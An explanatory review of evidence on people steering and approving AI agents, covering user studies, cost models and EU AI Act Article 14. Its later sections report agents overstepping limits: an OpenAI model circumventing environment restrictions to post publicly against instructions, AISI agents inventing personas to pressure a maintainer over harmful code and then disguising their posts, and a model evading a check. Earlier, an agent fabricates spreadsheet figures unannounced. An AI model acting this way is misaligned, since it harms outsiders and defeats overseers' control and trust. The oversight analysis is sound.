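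No people took part in the experiments. One model did the work, another played the person who knew what she wanted, and a model also scored the results. In the first experiment, the agent wrote the literature review for each of 40 research papers. Three reviews raised the score by about one point on every schedule, and the differences between schedules were too small to distinguish from chance. The late schedule cost more only because the reviewer had longer drafts to read. In the second experiment, the agent built ten web pages, and timing seemed to matter more. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 did best, and late reviews did clearly worse. But evenly spaced reviews scored higher than reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9, a schedule that follows the principle more closely. The results support reviewing the work and not leaving every review until the end, but they don't show that the gaps between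 reviews have to grow.

The proof also favors early reviews for a different reason than the billing example, where an early correction takes less work because less depends on the mistake. In the model, a review brings the agent back on course equally well whenever it happens, and early reviews take less effort only because the draft is shorter. Luo and Ding show that if reading took no effort, the gaps before each review should be equal, give or take one stage. The same is true if the engineer reads only the lines changed since her last review, as programmers usually do. With the numbers above, she would then do best to review after stages 3, 6 and 9, for a total of 8.2 compared with 9.0 for stages 1, 4 and 9. A person who rereads the whole report each time has more reason to review early.

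## Whether steering improves the results

Luo and Ding could work out the best moments for a review because their model assumes that reviews help. Only experiments can show whether steering helps with real work. An ideal experiment would randomly assign the same tasks to people alone, agents alone and people steering agents. Judges would score the results without knowing who produced them, and the experimenters would record how long each person spent. Each of the main experiments leaves some of this out, and several use a language model in place of the person. Steering often improved on what agents from 2024 and 2025 produced alone, but there is much less evidence that it was worth the person's time or that agents from late 2026 still need it.

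### What a person adds to an agent working alone

The best evidence from real users comes from *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), which tested a shared workspace where a person and an agent can edit the same document and message each other at any time. Ninety-nine people with relevant expertise or a practical need for the work took part in 150 sessions, 50 each for planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Users also judged the output of a fully autonomous version of the agent given the same opening request.

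They preferred the steered result in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. With only 50 sessions per task, the true rate for related work could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 79%.

The gap was widest for travel, where much depends on preferences that people don't think to state at the start. The autonomous agent had only the opening request, while the steered agent could ask which cities the person wanted to see. Being able to ask is a real advantage of steering, but a longer opening request might have provided some of the same benefit. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody gave the autonomous agent a full list of the person's wishes. The users also judged work that they had helped to make and would have recognised.

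Steering took more work on some tasks than others. In data analysis, the agent wrote and ran nearly all the code while people mostly thought of further questions to ask, and they rated the experience 4.06 out of 5. People writing a related work section rated it only 3.06. They had firm views on how to group the papers and often had to instruct the agent step by step. Some of them might have finished sooner by writing the section themselves, but the experiment had no group of people working alone for comparison.

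Upwork, a marketplace for hiring freelancers, reported a similar benefit in November 2025. On more than 300 client projects, feedback from human experts raised agents' completion rates by up to 70%. Upwork sells human expertise, so it has an interest in this result, and "up to" describes the most favourable case. Some failed projects would succeed on a second try without feedback, so a fair test would give the unaided agent another attempt. The figure compares agents with and without experts, so it doesn't show whether an expert working alone would have done better.

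Researchers can also measure the benefit of help by simulating the person who gives it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft web agent that writes its plan as a list of plain sentences and starts only after a user accepts it. The user can edit the plan, pause the run, or take over the agent's browser and hand it back. The agent also asks for approval before actions that look hard to undo.

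In one experiment, an agent attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web searches, files or code and have a single correct answer. A language model played the user. It commented on the agent's plan, helped when the agent asked, and answered the question itself if the agent gave no answer.

| Who helped the GPT-4o agent | Correct answers | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
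|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | None |
| o4-mini, a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with a human-written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The agent seems to need very little help here. It asked o4-mini for help on about seven questions but got about 20 more right, so most of the gain must have come from comments on the plan or from questions that o4-mini answered itself.

The result in the bottom row is harder to trust because this simulated user's solution plan often contained the correct answer. The simulated user gave the final answer to about 29 questions, and the total gain was about 35 questions, so most of the gain could have come from those answers. Mozannar and colleagues did tune the simulated user's instructions to stop it from telling the agent the answer, and report that this worked in all but 6% of the cases where the agent answered for itself.

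The researchers consider their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time. But a real person rarely has a written solution, and someone who had one would have little reason to use the agent.

Real people took part only in a usability study. Twelve of them spent an hour with the system and ran three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. They found it easy to use (74.58 out of 100 on a standard scale), though only five wanted to use it often. The study didn't measure whether their involvement improved the results.

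### Whether the agent saves the person work

People working alone answer about 92% of GAIA questions correctly, far more than the agent did with either helper. So steering makes sense on these questions only if it takes a person much less time than answering them alone. Mozannar and colleagues argue that it would take a fraction of the time. That is plausible because the agent asks for help so rarely, but they used a simulated user and so could not measure human time.

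In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford timed people and agents on the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, administrative calculation, writing and design. They hired 48 freelancers, who could use any software they liked, including AI. The four agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

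| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on automatic checks | 84.6% | 47.3% |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Average cost per task | $24.79 | $0.94 or $2.39 (OpenHands only) |

On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. But that figure excludes the time a person would need to check which results were good. In one task, an agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it put invented but plausible amounts in a spreadsheet without saying so. A person who checks every amount against the bills has to redo most of the original job.

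Wang and colleagues propose giving agents the steps that are easy to program and leaving the rest to people. In their example, Manus had got stuck on a data-analysis task because it couldn't navigate to the files. After a person fetched them, Manus did the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

This example finally includes all three arrangements: the agent alone failed, the person alone was slow, and the two together were fast and correct. But it is an illustration rather than a trial, because the researchers already knew where the agent had failed and chose an obstacle that a person could remove in one step at the start. They didn't run mixed teams on all 16 tasks, so the 68.7% saving can't be taken as typical of such teams. The person also did part of the job and handed it over, rather than steering the agent.

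The freelancers' own use of AI provides a little more evidence. Those who used it for single steps, such as finding ideas for a logo, worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. Those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, because they spent their time reviewing and repairing what it produced. However, the freelancers used AI in only about a quarter of their sessions and handed over the whole task in only a quarter of those, so the slowdown is based on about three sessions. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suspect that those who handed over everything knew less about the work to begin with.

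Random assignment avoids that problem. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used it in a 2025 trial that Wang and colleagues cite in support of their explanation. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. But the developers' mistaken belief is a reason to be cautious about studies such as *Collaborative Gym* that rely on users' judgement of whether working with an agent was worthwhile.

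In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up in which developers appeared to work faster with newer AI tools. METR considered its estimate of the speed-up unreliable because many developers kept tasks out of the study that they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks. Both trials compared people working with and without AI, so neither shows whether an agent would have done as well alone.

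### What working together costs

Steering takes the person's time, and it may also make the agent less likely to finish, because the agent has to deal with messages and with changes it didn't make. Shao and colleagues found this when they repeated their three tasks with a simulated user, which had information about each task that the agent lacked. Each run was limited to 30 steps. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the share of finished runs multiplied by their average quality, so an unfinished run counts as zero.

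| Task | Finished: alone | Finished: steered | Quality when finished: alone | Quality when finished: steered | Overall: alone | Overall: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 87.3% | 73.5% | 0.591 | 0.667 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Related work | 96.0% | 97.0% | 0.583 | 0.658 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 99.1% | 89.1% | 0.408 | 0.434 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Shao and colleagues tested four models on the three tasks. The finished work was better with steering in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, but when unfinished runs count as zero, steering helped in only five. Which measure is right depends on what happens after an unfinished run. If the person can carry on, little is lost. With real users, every session ended in a finished result, but the users got there by persisting, so part of the loss was in their time rather than in the results.

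The agent's design also affected the results. The steered agent in the table decided at each point whether to act, send a message or wait. A simpler version could exchange messages but did not make this decision, and it scored 0.311 on data analysis, well below the 0.408 that GPT-4o scored working alone.

The agents often worked poorly with people even with the extra step. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real people, such as an agent continuing to work without telling the person what it was doing. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by ignoring a suggestion and hitting the same error again.

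More partners can make coordination even harder. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, used the same software to pair an agent with up to two simulated people. One was told to act as a data analyst and the other as a researcher. The teams answered 38 questions about archaeological data three times each, such as the century in which copper first peaked.

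Half of the teams in the table worked without a fixed structure. The others first wrote a shared record of who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. They also decided who had to approve which actions, and the software enforced those requirements.

| Team | Score without structure | Score with structure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | Not applicable |
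| Agent and analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent, analyst and researcher | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The copper question shows how a useful comment can go unused. In the unstructured team, the analyst asked for broader evidence, but nothing required the agent to respond. The agent recorded a peak in the 9th century BCE, but the correct answer was the 35th. In the structured team, the analyst had to check the method before the agent could write its answer, and the agent found the right peak.

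Each score has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07, so the only clear difference is between the structured and unstructured teams of three. The best team scored 0.76 and the agent alone scored 0.71, but that difference could be due to chance. Structure also raised the average number of messages in the three-member teams from 6 to 18 per session, and real people would have had to read and write most of them.

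The study is weak evidence that adding real people does harm, because no real people took part. The same model, DeepSeek V3.2, played every member of the team. The simulated analyst had a different job description from the agent but no knowledge of archaeology that the agent lacked, so the team did not meet the second condition for the joint zone. A real archaeologist might know, for example, that a sudden rise in copper reflects one unusually rich site. The study does measure the effect of coordinating with a partner who has little to add. In these teams, coordination made the answers worse unless someone had the job of acting on each comment.

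Kotalwar and colleagues also cite an experiment with an automated research system in which intervening at selected points worked better than closely overseeing every step. That experiment had no live participants either, but its result, like theirs, indicates that how the team uses a person's input matters as well as how much she gives.

### An agent in place of a colleague

An agent can also replace another person on a team. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit an ad. The teams produced 11,024 ads. Independent raters scored them, and the researchers then ran them on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times.

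People working with an agent produced 50% more ads per worker than people working in pairs. If "worker" means only the humans, a person with an agent made 75 ads for every 100 made by a human pair, so the higher output per worker came from needing one person instead of two.

Teams with an agent wrote better ad text, while human pairs had better images. On X, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. Ads with better text got more clicks and were read for longer. Ads with better images had a lower cost per click, but the effect of images was not statistically significant. The ads from teams with an agent were also more alike, which is a drawback for an advertiser who wants to try out different ideas.

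Ju and Aral recorded every message and edit, so they could see how people directed the agent. People paired with an agent sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. They also gave more instructions and spent less effort on getting along with their partner. Human-agent teams that kept their messages to the task made more and better ads, while in human pairs friendly conversation was associated with higher output.

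These patterns don't prove that giving clear instructions caused the better results. Ju and Aral randomly assigned people's partners but not how people talked to them, and people who already knew something about advertising may have given more instructions. Ju and Aral also found that people who delegated more to the agent got better text but no better images, which fits a division of labour in which the agent writes and the person picks the picture.

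The experiment shows that an agent can replace a human partner on this task without an obvious loss in results. It didn't test whether the remaining person was useful, because no agent worked alone. An agent producing ads by itself for a few cents each might have matched the better text. No person worked alone either, so part of the 50% could reflect how much two people slow each other down.

### Older results and newer agents

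Most of this evidence is about agents much weaker than today's, and none of it compares a steered agent with all the alternatives on the same full set of tasks.

| Experiment | Model behind the agent | Who steered | Compared with | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues (shared workspace) | GPT-4o, 2024 | 99 people | Agent alone | Person alone |
| Mozannar and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | Simulated users | Agent alone, typical human score | Real people steering |
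| Wang and colleagues | Four agents from 2025 | A person who fetched files in one rerun | Agent alone, person alone | A trial of mixed teams |
| Ju and Aral | Dall-E 3, 2023, for the images | People recruited online | Human pairs | Agent alone, person alone |
| Kotalwar and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2, 2025 | Simulated users | Agent alone | Real people, person alone |

None of these experiments had real people steering an agent built on a model from mid-2026 or later. The maze experiment included GPT 5.6 Sol, but the experiment was very small and its task was very different from office work.

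The GAIA results suggest that switching to a better model can improve an agent's results about as much as steering does. Agents running on GPT-4o answered 42.6% of the questions correctly when o4-mini helped them. When Mozannar and colleagues ran the agents on o4-mini without help, the agents answered 42.5% correctly. The two figures come from different sets of GAIA questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

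In the freelancer study, a change of model may also have removed most of the room for a person to improve the agent's work on writing tasks. OpenHands scored 50.0% on these tasks with GPT-4o and 91.7% with Claude Sonnet 4, close to the 94.4% that people scored. There were only two writing tasks, so the exact figures mean little.

The agent's failure rate when it works alone limits how much steering can be worth, because a person can only rescue runs that would have failed. In the billing example, steering costs an extra $40 of the engineer's time, and turning a failure into a success is worth $600. Once the agent succeeds alone more than about 93% of the time, even perfect steering costs more than it adds. A company that still relies on a test of an older agent may not notice when a task has passed that point.

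Better models won't remove every benefit of steering in the same way. A traveller would still have to say that her father struggles with changing planes. But a better agent might ask her about this before it starts, and then she might not have to watch it work. So the 86% preference for steered travel plans probably overstates what continuous steering adds now, even if travellers' own preferences matter just as much.

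People also give better agents harder work. A developer who no longer needs to steer an agent through a bug fix may ask it to redesign the program, and steering may be worthwhile again. To find out where people are useful now, researchers need to test current agents on tasks those agents still fail.

### Research that nobody steered

Open-ended research is one such task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers not yet public. The researchers who wrote the papers, four of whom also co-wrote the study, had submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about a method for detecting when new data differs from the data that a model for tables was built to handle.

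The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. At least one author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 (reject) and the data paper a 1 (strong reject).

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

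The agents' decisions about the research were much worse. In the data project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of resuming its search for a solution, it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. In the persona project, the agent planned to explore for around 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early attempts.

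Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data. But it also failed to produce a new method, and it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

In the Opus runs, Kirgis and colleagues worked around a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but nobody steered the research. The study therefore has no steered agent to compare with the agents that worked alone. The original papers provide only a rough comparison with people working alone, because those people spent months on them. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question.

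It seems a person could have prevented these failures with little effort. An author who checked the data project after 14 hours would have had the judgement the agent lacked, and would probably have objected to giving up on six ideas after such small tests. One short message might have changed how the agent used the remaining 110 hours.

But the agents had already received similar advice. One of the AI reviewers they sent their drafts to pointed out that negative results from six hand-designed measures don't prove that nothing would work. The agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same approach. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the papers could be. They might have treated an author's message the same way.

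A human author could have named the one problem that mattered and stopped the run until the agent dealt with it. The AI reviewers did neither. They listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. It is unknown whether an author's steering would have produced a publishable paper. OpenAI's figures on interventions also don't show whether the interventions improved the results.

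Two papers are also a very small sample and provide little evidence about more routine research. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed the test and interpreted the failures. They have released reviews and records so that others can check their interpretation.

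They plan to test more papers and newer models, and a small change to the design would let them test steering too. In half of the runs, an original author could send the agent one short message a day. In the other half, the agent could receive a standard daily message telling it to reconsider its approach. Outside experts could then grade all the papers without knowing which group they came from. The comparison would show whether the author's knowledge made a difference or whether any prompt to reconsider would work as well.

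## Actions that need a person's authority

A trial of that kind would show whether an author's steering leads to a better paper. Suppose it found no benefit at all. A company might still want its agents to stop and ask before certain actions, such as paying refunds, deleting records or writing to strangers, because of what could go wrong and who would have to answer for it. The argument has five steps:

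1. Some actions can't be undone, or affect people who never agreed to them.
2. Agents sometimes go beyond their instructions, and testing can't bring the rate to zero.
3. A person who can refuse an action lowers the expected harm.
4. Asking her costs less than the harm it prevents.
5. Somebody has to be answerable for what the agent does.

If all of this is true of an action, a person should have to approve it, even if the agent usually judges better than she does. But she would only have a veto, and the agent would still choose the goal and the method, so this argument for approval has little bearing on steering.

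### Two papers against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that people should keep some control over every agent, however capable it becomes. They rank agents on five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program; at the third, it picks tools and their inputs; at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, which they call full autonomy, it writes and runs new code.

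"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" identifies 14 values, such as privacy, safety and consistency, in statements about agents from research, product marketing and industry surveys. It examines how rising autonomy affects each value and concludes that the risks grow as people hand over more control. It identifies safety risks as the most concerning, because these can kill people and also lead to breaches of privacy and security.

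The review by Mitchell and colleagues argues from reasoning and doesn't measure the risk at any level of autonomy. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although they list assistance and efficiency among the things that may improve as autonomy rises. Their top level is also too broad. The billing agent writes and runs new code, so it would count as fully autonomous even if the engineer approved every command. Elsewhere they limit the term to agents whose code can go beyond preset constraints, which fits their argument better.

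Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, also oppose full autonomy, but only for now. They write the value of an agent system as

U = V·S − C_h − C_e

where V is the value of a successful task, S is the success rate, C_h is the cost of the people involved and C_e is the cost of errors, including harm to reputation and to society. The right amount of human involvement is the amount that makes U largest. This is close to the net-value rule for the billing fault. Zou and colleagues put no numbers on any of the terms, so the formula describes the trade-off without settling it.

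They expect the right amount of human involvement to shrink as AI improves, and would accept almost none if an agent were reliable enough. Mitchell and colleagues would object even then, so they need a reason for human control that doesn't depend on how often the agent is wrong.

### What can't be undone

Irreversibility and lack of consent are separate problems. If the engineer lets an agent erase the only copy of her own notes, nobody can restore them, but she accepted that risk. If the agent overcharges 5,000 customers, the company can refund them, but they never agreed to let an agent work on their accounts.

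Companies can often make an action easier to reverse. If outgoing emails wait in a queue for an hour, the engineer can withdraw one if she notices a mistake in that time. This may be less work for her than approving every email, and she doesn't have to spot the mistake at the moment the agent asks.

Her approval also doesn't make the charge fair or mean that the customers agreed to it. At most, it makes the action subject to the rules that the company's staff follow, so that a customer who complains can reach someone who had the authority to decide.

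Waiting can do permanent harm too. If a bank's agent sees a theft in progress and waits for approval to freeze the account, the money may be gone before anyone answers. Zou and colleagues concede that involving people may be too slow for some urgent work. The fact that an action can't be undone is therefore a reason to require approval only when waiting is safer than acting.

### A model that posted in public against instructions

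OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found an improvement. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on a public website. Restrictions on the test environment should have prevented the model from doing so, but it spent an hour looking for a way around them, found one, and posted the results publicly.

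The conflicting instructions may explain where the model posted, but not why it worked around a barrier where earlier models had given up. The persistence that made the new model useful for research also made it more likely to break out, so a more capable agent won't necessarily stay within its instructions.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries credit it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The post did no harm because the idea was a good one. If it had contained customers' bank details, the withdrawal would have come too late.

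OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity, including an attempt to get into other employees' machines without a good reason, which some companies would take more seriously.

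OpenAI had seen no serious breach in the several weeks since it restored access, but it doesn't report how many runs that covers. If an agent completes n test runs without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, that limit is 0.3%, which would allow up to 300 incidents in the next 100,000 runs. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which OpenAI's tests did not.

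Testing can therefore lower the rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. The same is true of employees, who also break rules. To decide whether an agent needs approval, we also need to know how much harm a breach would do and whether anyone would stop it.

### A maintainer who refused

A second case from July 2026 is better evidence about what a refusal can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents turned to real people and organisations outside the exercise, which nobody had authorised. The counts by model follow from the totals in the report:

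| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse of the models for hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. AISI isn't certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

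Unlike the model in OpenAI's case, the agents did not break an explicit ban, because nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI had not thought such an instruction was clearly necessary, though no one would have approved what the agents did. Some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior.

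In the most serious case, an agent offered harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, which stopped the attempt, but the agent kept its goal. It then edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

The maintainer, who had the power to refuse, probably prevented real harm here, but wasn't overseeing the agent and had never agreed to take part in a test. The people responsible for the agent weren't watching it. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and then stopped all the runs within an hour. The case therefore supports requiring a person's approval before an action can go ahead. It is much weaker evidence that a person on the loop will step in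 on time.

It is also only one success. When a maintainer accepts harmful code, the mistake may never be discovered, so we can't use a collection of refusals to estimate how often people refuse when they should. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance" instead of a reliable technical barrier.

At OpenAI, nobody could refuse the public post because the model made it without requesting approval. The model got around the restriction on its environment, which was already a kind of refusal. A person's right to refuse an action lowers the expected harm only if the software holds the action until the person answers.

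Even then, the person needs to know what the action is for. In another incident that OpenAI describes, a model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and evaded an automatic check through steps that could each look acceptable. A person reviewing one step at a time might have approved them all. The model openly described what it was doing in its comments, so someone who read the whole run could have known. An approval request should therefore include the action, its purpose, and what led up to it.

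### When the person errs more than the agent

The case for autonomy is strongest where the agent makes fewer mistakes than the person who would check it. The agent is also faster, can handle thousands of cases at once, and works all night. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that hunger or bad sleep can change how people treat customers, but not how agents do. Zou and colleagues consider the objection that human feedback is often noisy, biased or wrong, and could make an agent worse.

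Suppose an agent is right about whether to pay a claim 99% of the time, and a clerk is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that half of all claims are valid and that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the clerk's. When the agent wants to pay and the clerk objects, the agent is right about 84% of the time. If the clerk has the final say and overrules the payment, she will usually be rejecting a valid claim. This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone in experiments where the AI was the better partner.

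Zou and colleagues reply that even imperfect feedback often contains knowledge of the situation that the agent lacks. That is true when a clerk has spoken to the claimant, but not when the clerk has read only the same form as the agent. Mitchell and colleagues reply that language models are also inconsistent, and that treating everyone alike can be unfair to people who need more help. Their evidence on inconsistency comes from studies of models from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for current ones, but their point about fairness doesn't depend on which model is used.

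A better reply is that a veto can be worth having even if it is usually wrong. In the example, the clerk's objection is correct about 16% of the time. If paying an invalid claim does more than about five times as much harm as refusing a valid one, blocking the payment is still better on average. That might be true when the money would go abroad and couldn't be recovered, but it wouldn't be when a valid claimant needs the money for rent.

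The calculation also depends on the person and the agent making different mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, when US military computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Evidence from a separate source prevented a disaster, and an officer who had looked only at the faulty display could not have helped. Another computer could in principle have made the same comparison, so the incident is a good reason not to let one system act on its own evidence, but a weaker reason to require that a human do the second check.

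### What an approval step costs

The rule for when a stop is worth making can be adapted to approvals by counting the good actions that the person blocks by mistake. The expected benefit of asking her about an action is

q·d·L − (1 − q)·f·V − c

Here q is the chance that the proposed action is harmful, d is the chance that the person refuses a harmful action, and L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. f is the chance that she refuses a good action, and V is the value lost when she does. c is the loss from the time and delay of each request.

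In an example with invented numbers, an agent proposes a harmful action once in 200 times. The person reviewing its proposals refuses 70% of the harmful actions and 2% of the good ones. A good action is worth $50, and each request for approval costs $5. Asking for approval is worthwhile if a harmful action would cost more than about $1,700. If the person refuses only 20% of the harmful actions, that threshold rises to about $6,000. If she still refuses 70% but only one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, it rises to about $86,000.

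So a better agent removes the reason to require approval for ordinary actions, but not for very costly ones. The cost also stays small if the agent asks only about actions that can't be undone. At the 0.8% rate that Anthropic found across tool calls, an agent making 40 calls per run would average about one request every three runs. Zou and colleagues likewise recommend involving people only at critical points. They respond to general worries about expense by arguing that errors may cost far more than the people do. This is true where L is large, but it may well be false for a $50 action.

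Restricting what an agent can do often prevents harm with less effort than having a person review its actions. An agent that can't reach the public internet can't post on it, and no one has to check each action. After its incident, AISI decided to tighten internet access and to monitor evaluations as they run. L should therefore count only the harm that such limits don't prevent. A person is most useful for actions that no rule can sort in advance, such as an unusual refund that could be a kindness or a fraud.

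*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes separate software that handles approvals for all of a company's agents. The software looks up who has the authority for each decision and sends them the request. A refund request, for example, might go to the finance director. The paper also suggests that when people keep approving similar actions, the company may be able to automate the decision.

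After a run of approvals, it is sensible for the agent to stop asking about small refunds, but the run is weak evidence about rare and severe harms. Even if the director reads 300 requests carefully and finds nothing wrong, as many as 1% of such requests could still be harmful, by the same arithmetic as for test runs. If she has stopped reading them, her approvals are no evidence at all. She, or whoever gave her the authority, should decide whether the agent can stop asking her, because the risk is theirs to accept.

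### Who answers for the action

Zou and colleagues point out that the law doesn't hold an agent accountable, and that it can be hard to tell whether the developer or the company using the agent is at fault. They see an advantage in human involvement because a supervisor "can often be designated the responsible party".

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the danger in this a "moral crumple zone". A person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and those who built it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This could easily have happened to the maintainer in the AISI case. If the invented people had succeeded, the maintainer's name would have been on the approval of the harmful code, although AISI's decisions had made the attempt possible.

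Someone can also answer for actions without approving each one, as with the finance director's small refunds. The need for someone to be answerable is therefore a reason to decide in advance who is responsible for an agent. It is a reason to require approval case by case only when the person affected is entitled to have someone consider her case, as she might be when an office stops her benefits.

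One reply to Elish is to match blame to control. The person who approves an action should answer for what she could have seen and stopped. Whoever set the agent's permissions, wrote the approval screen or gave her 200 requests an hour should answer for the rest. To apply this, a company has to record what each request showed and how long she had to decide. AISI follows the same principle in its account of its own incident. It lists open internet access and the lack of purpose-built monitoring as causes, and admits that it was too slow to revisit its judgement of the risk as models improved.

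The reply works only if companies and courts divide the blame this way, and blaming the person who clicked "approve" is much easier. Zou and colleagues themselves warn that liability becomes complicated when nobody can clearly attribute what an agent did. The other remedy is to give the overseer real control.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has tried to write that control into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the text as amended in July 2026, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

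- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the law requires more oversight where a system is riskier or more autonomous. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so someone on the loop with a working stop button could be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum,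 where a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how independently it acts. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds credit assessment and law enforcement. A second high-risk group is AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

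Article 14 would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that repairs billing code. It would have been little help with OpenAI's research model or AISI's hacking exercise, because neither was one of the listed uses.

The duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the two new starting dates:

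| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| New systems for the listed uses, such as hiring or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the date for their group | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

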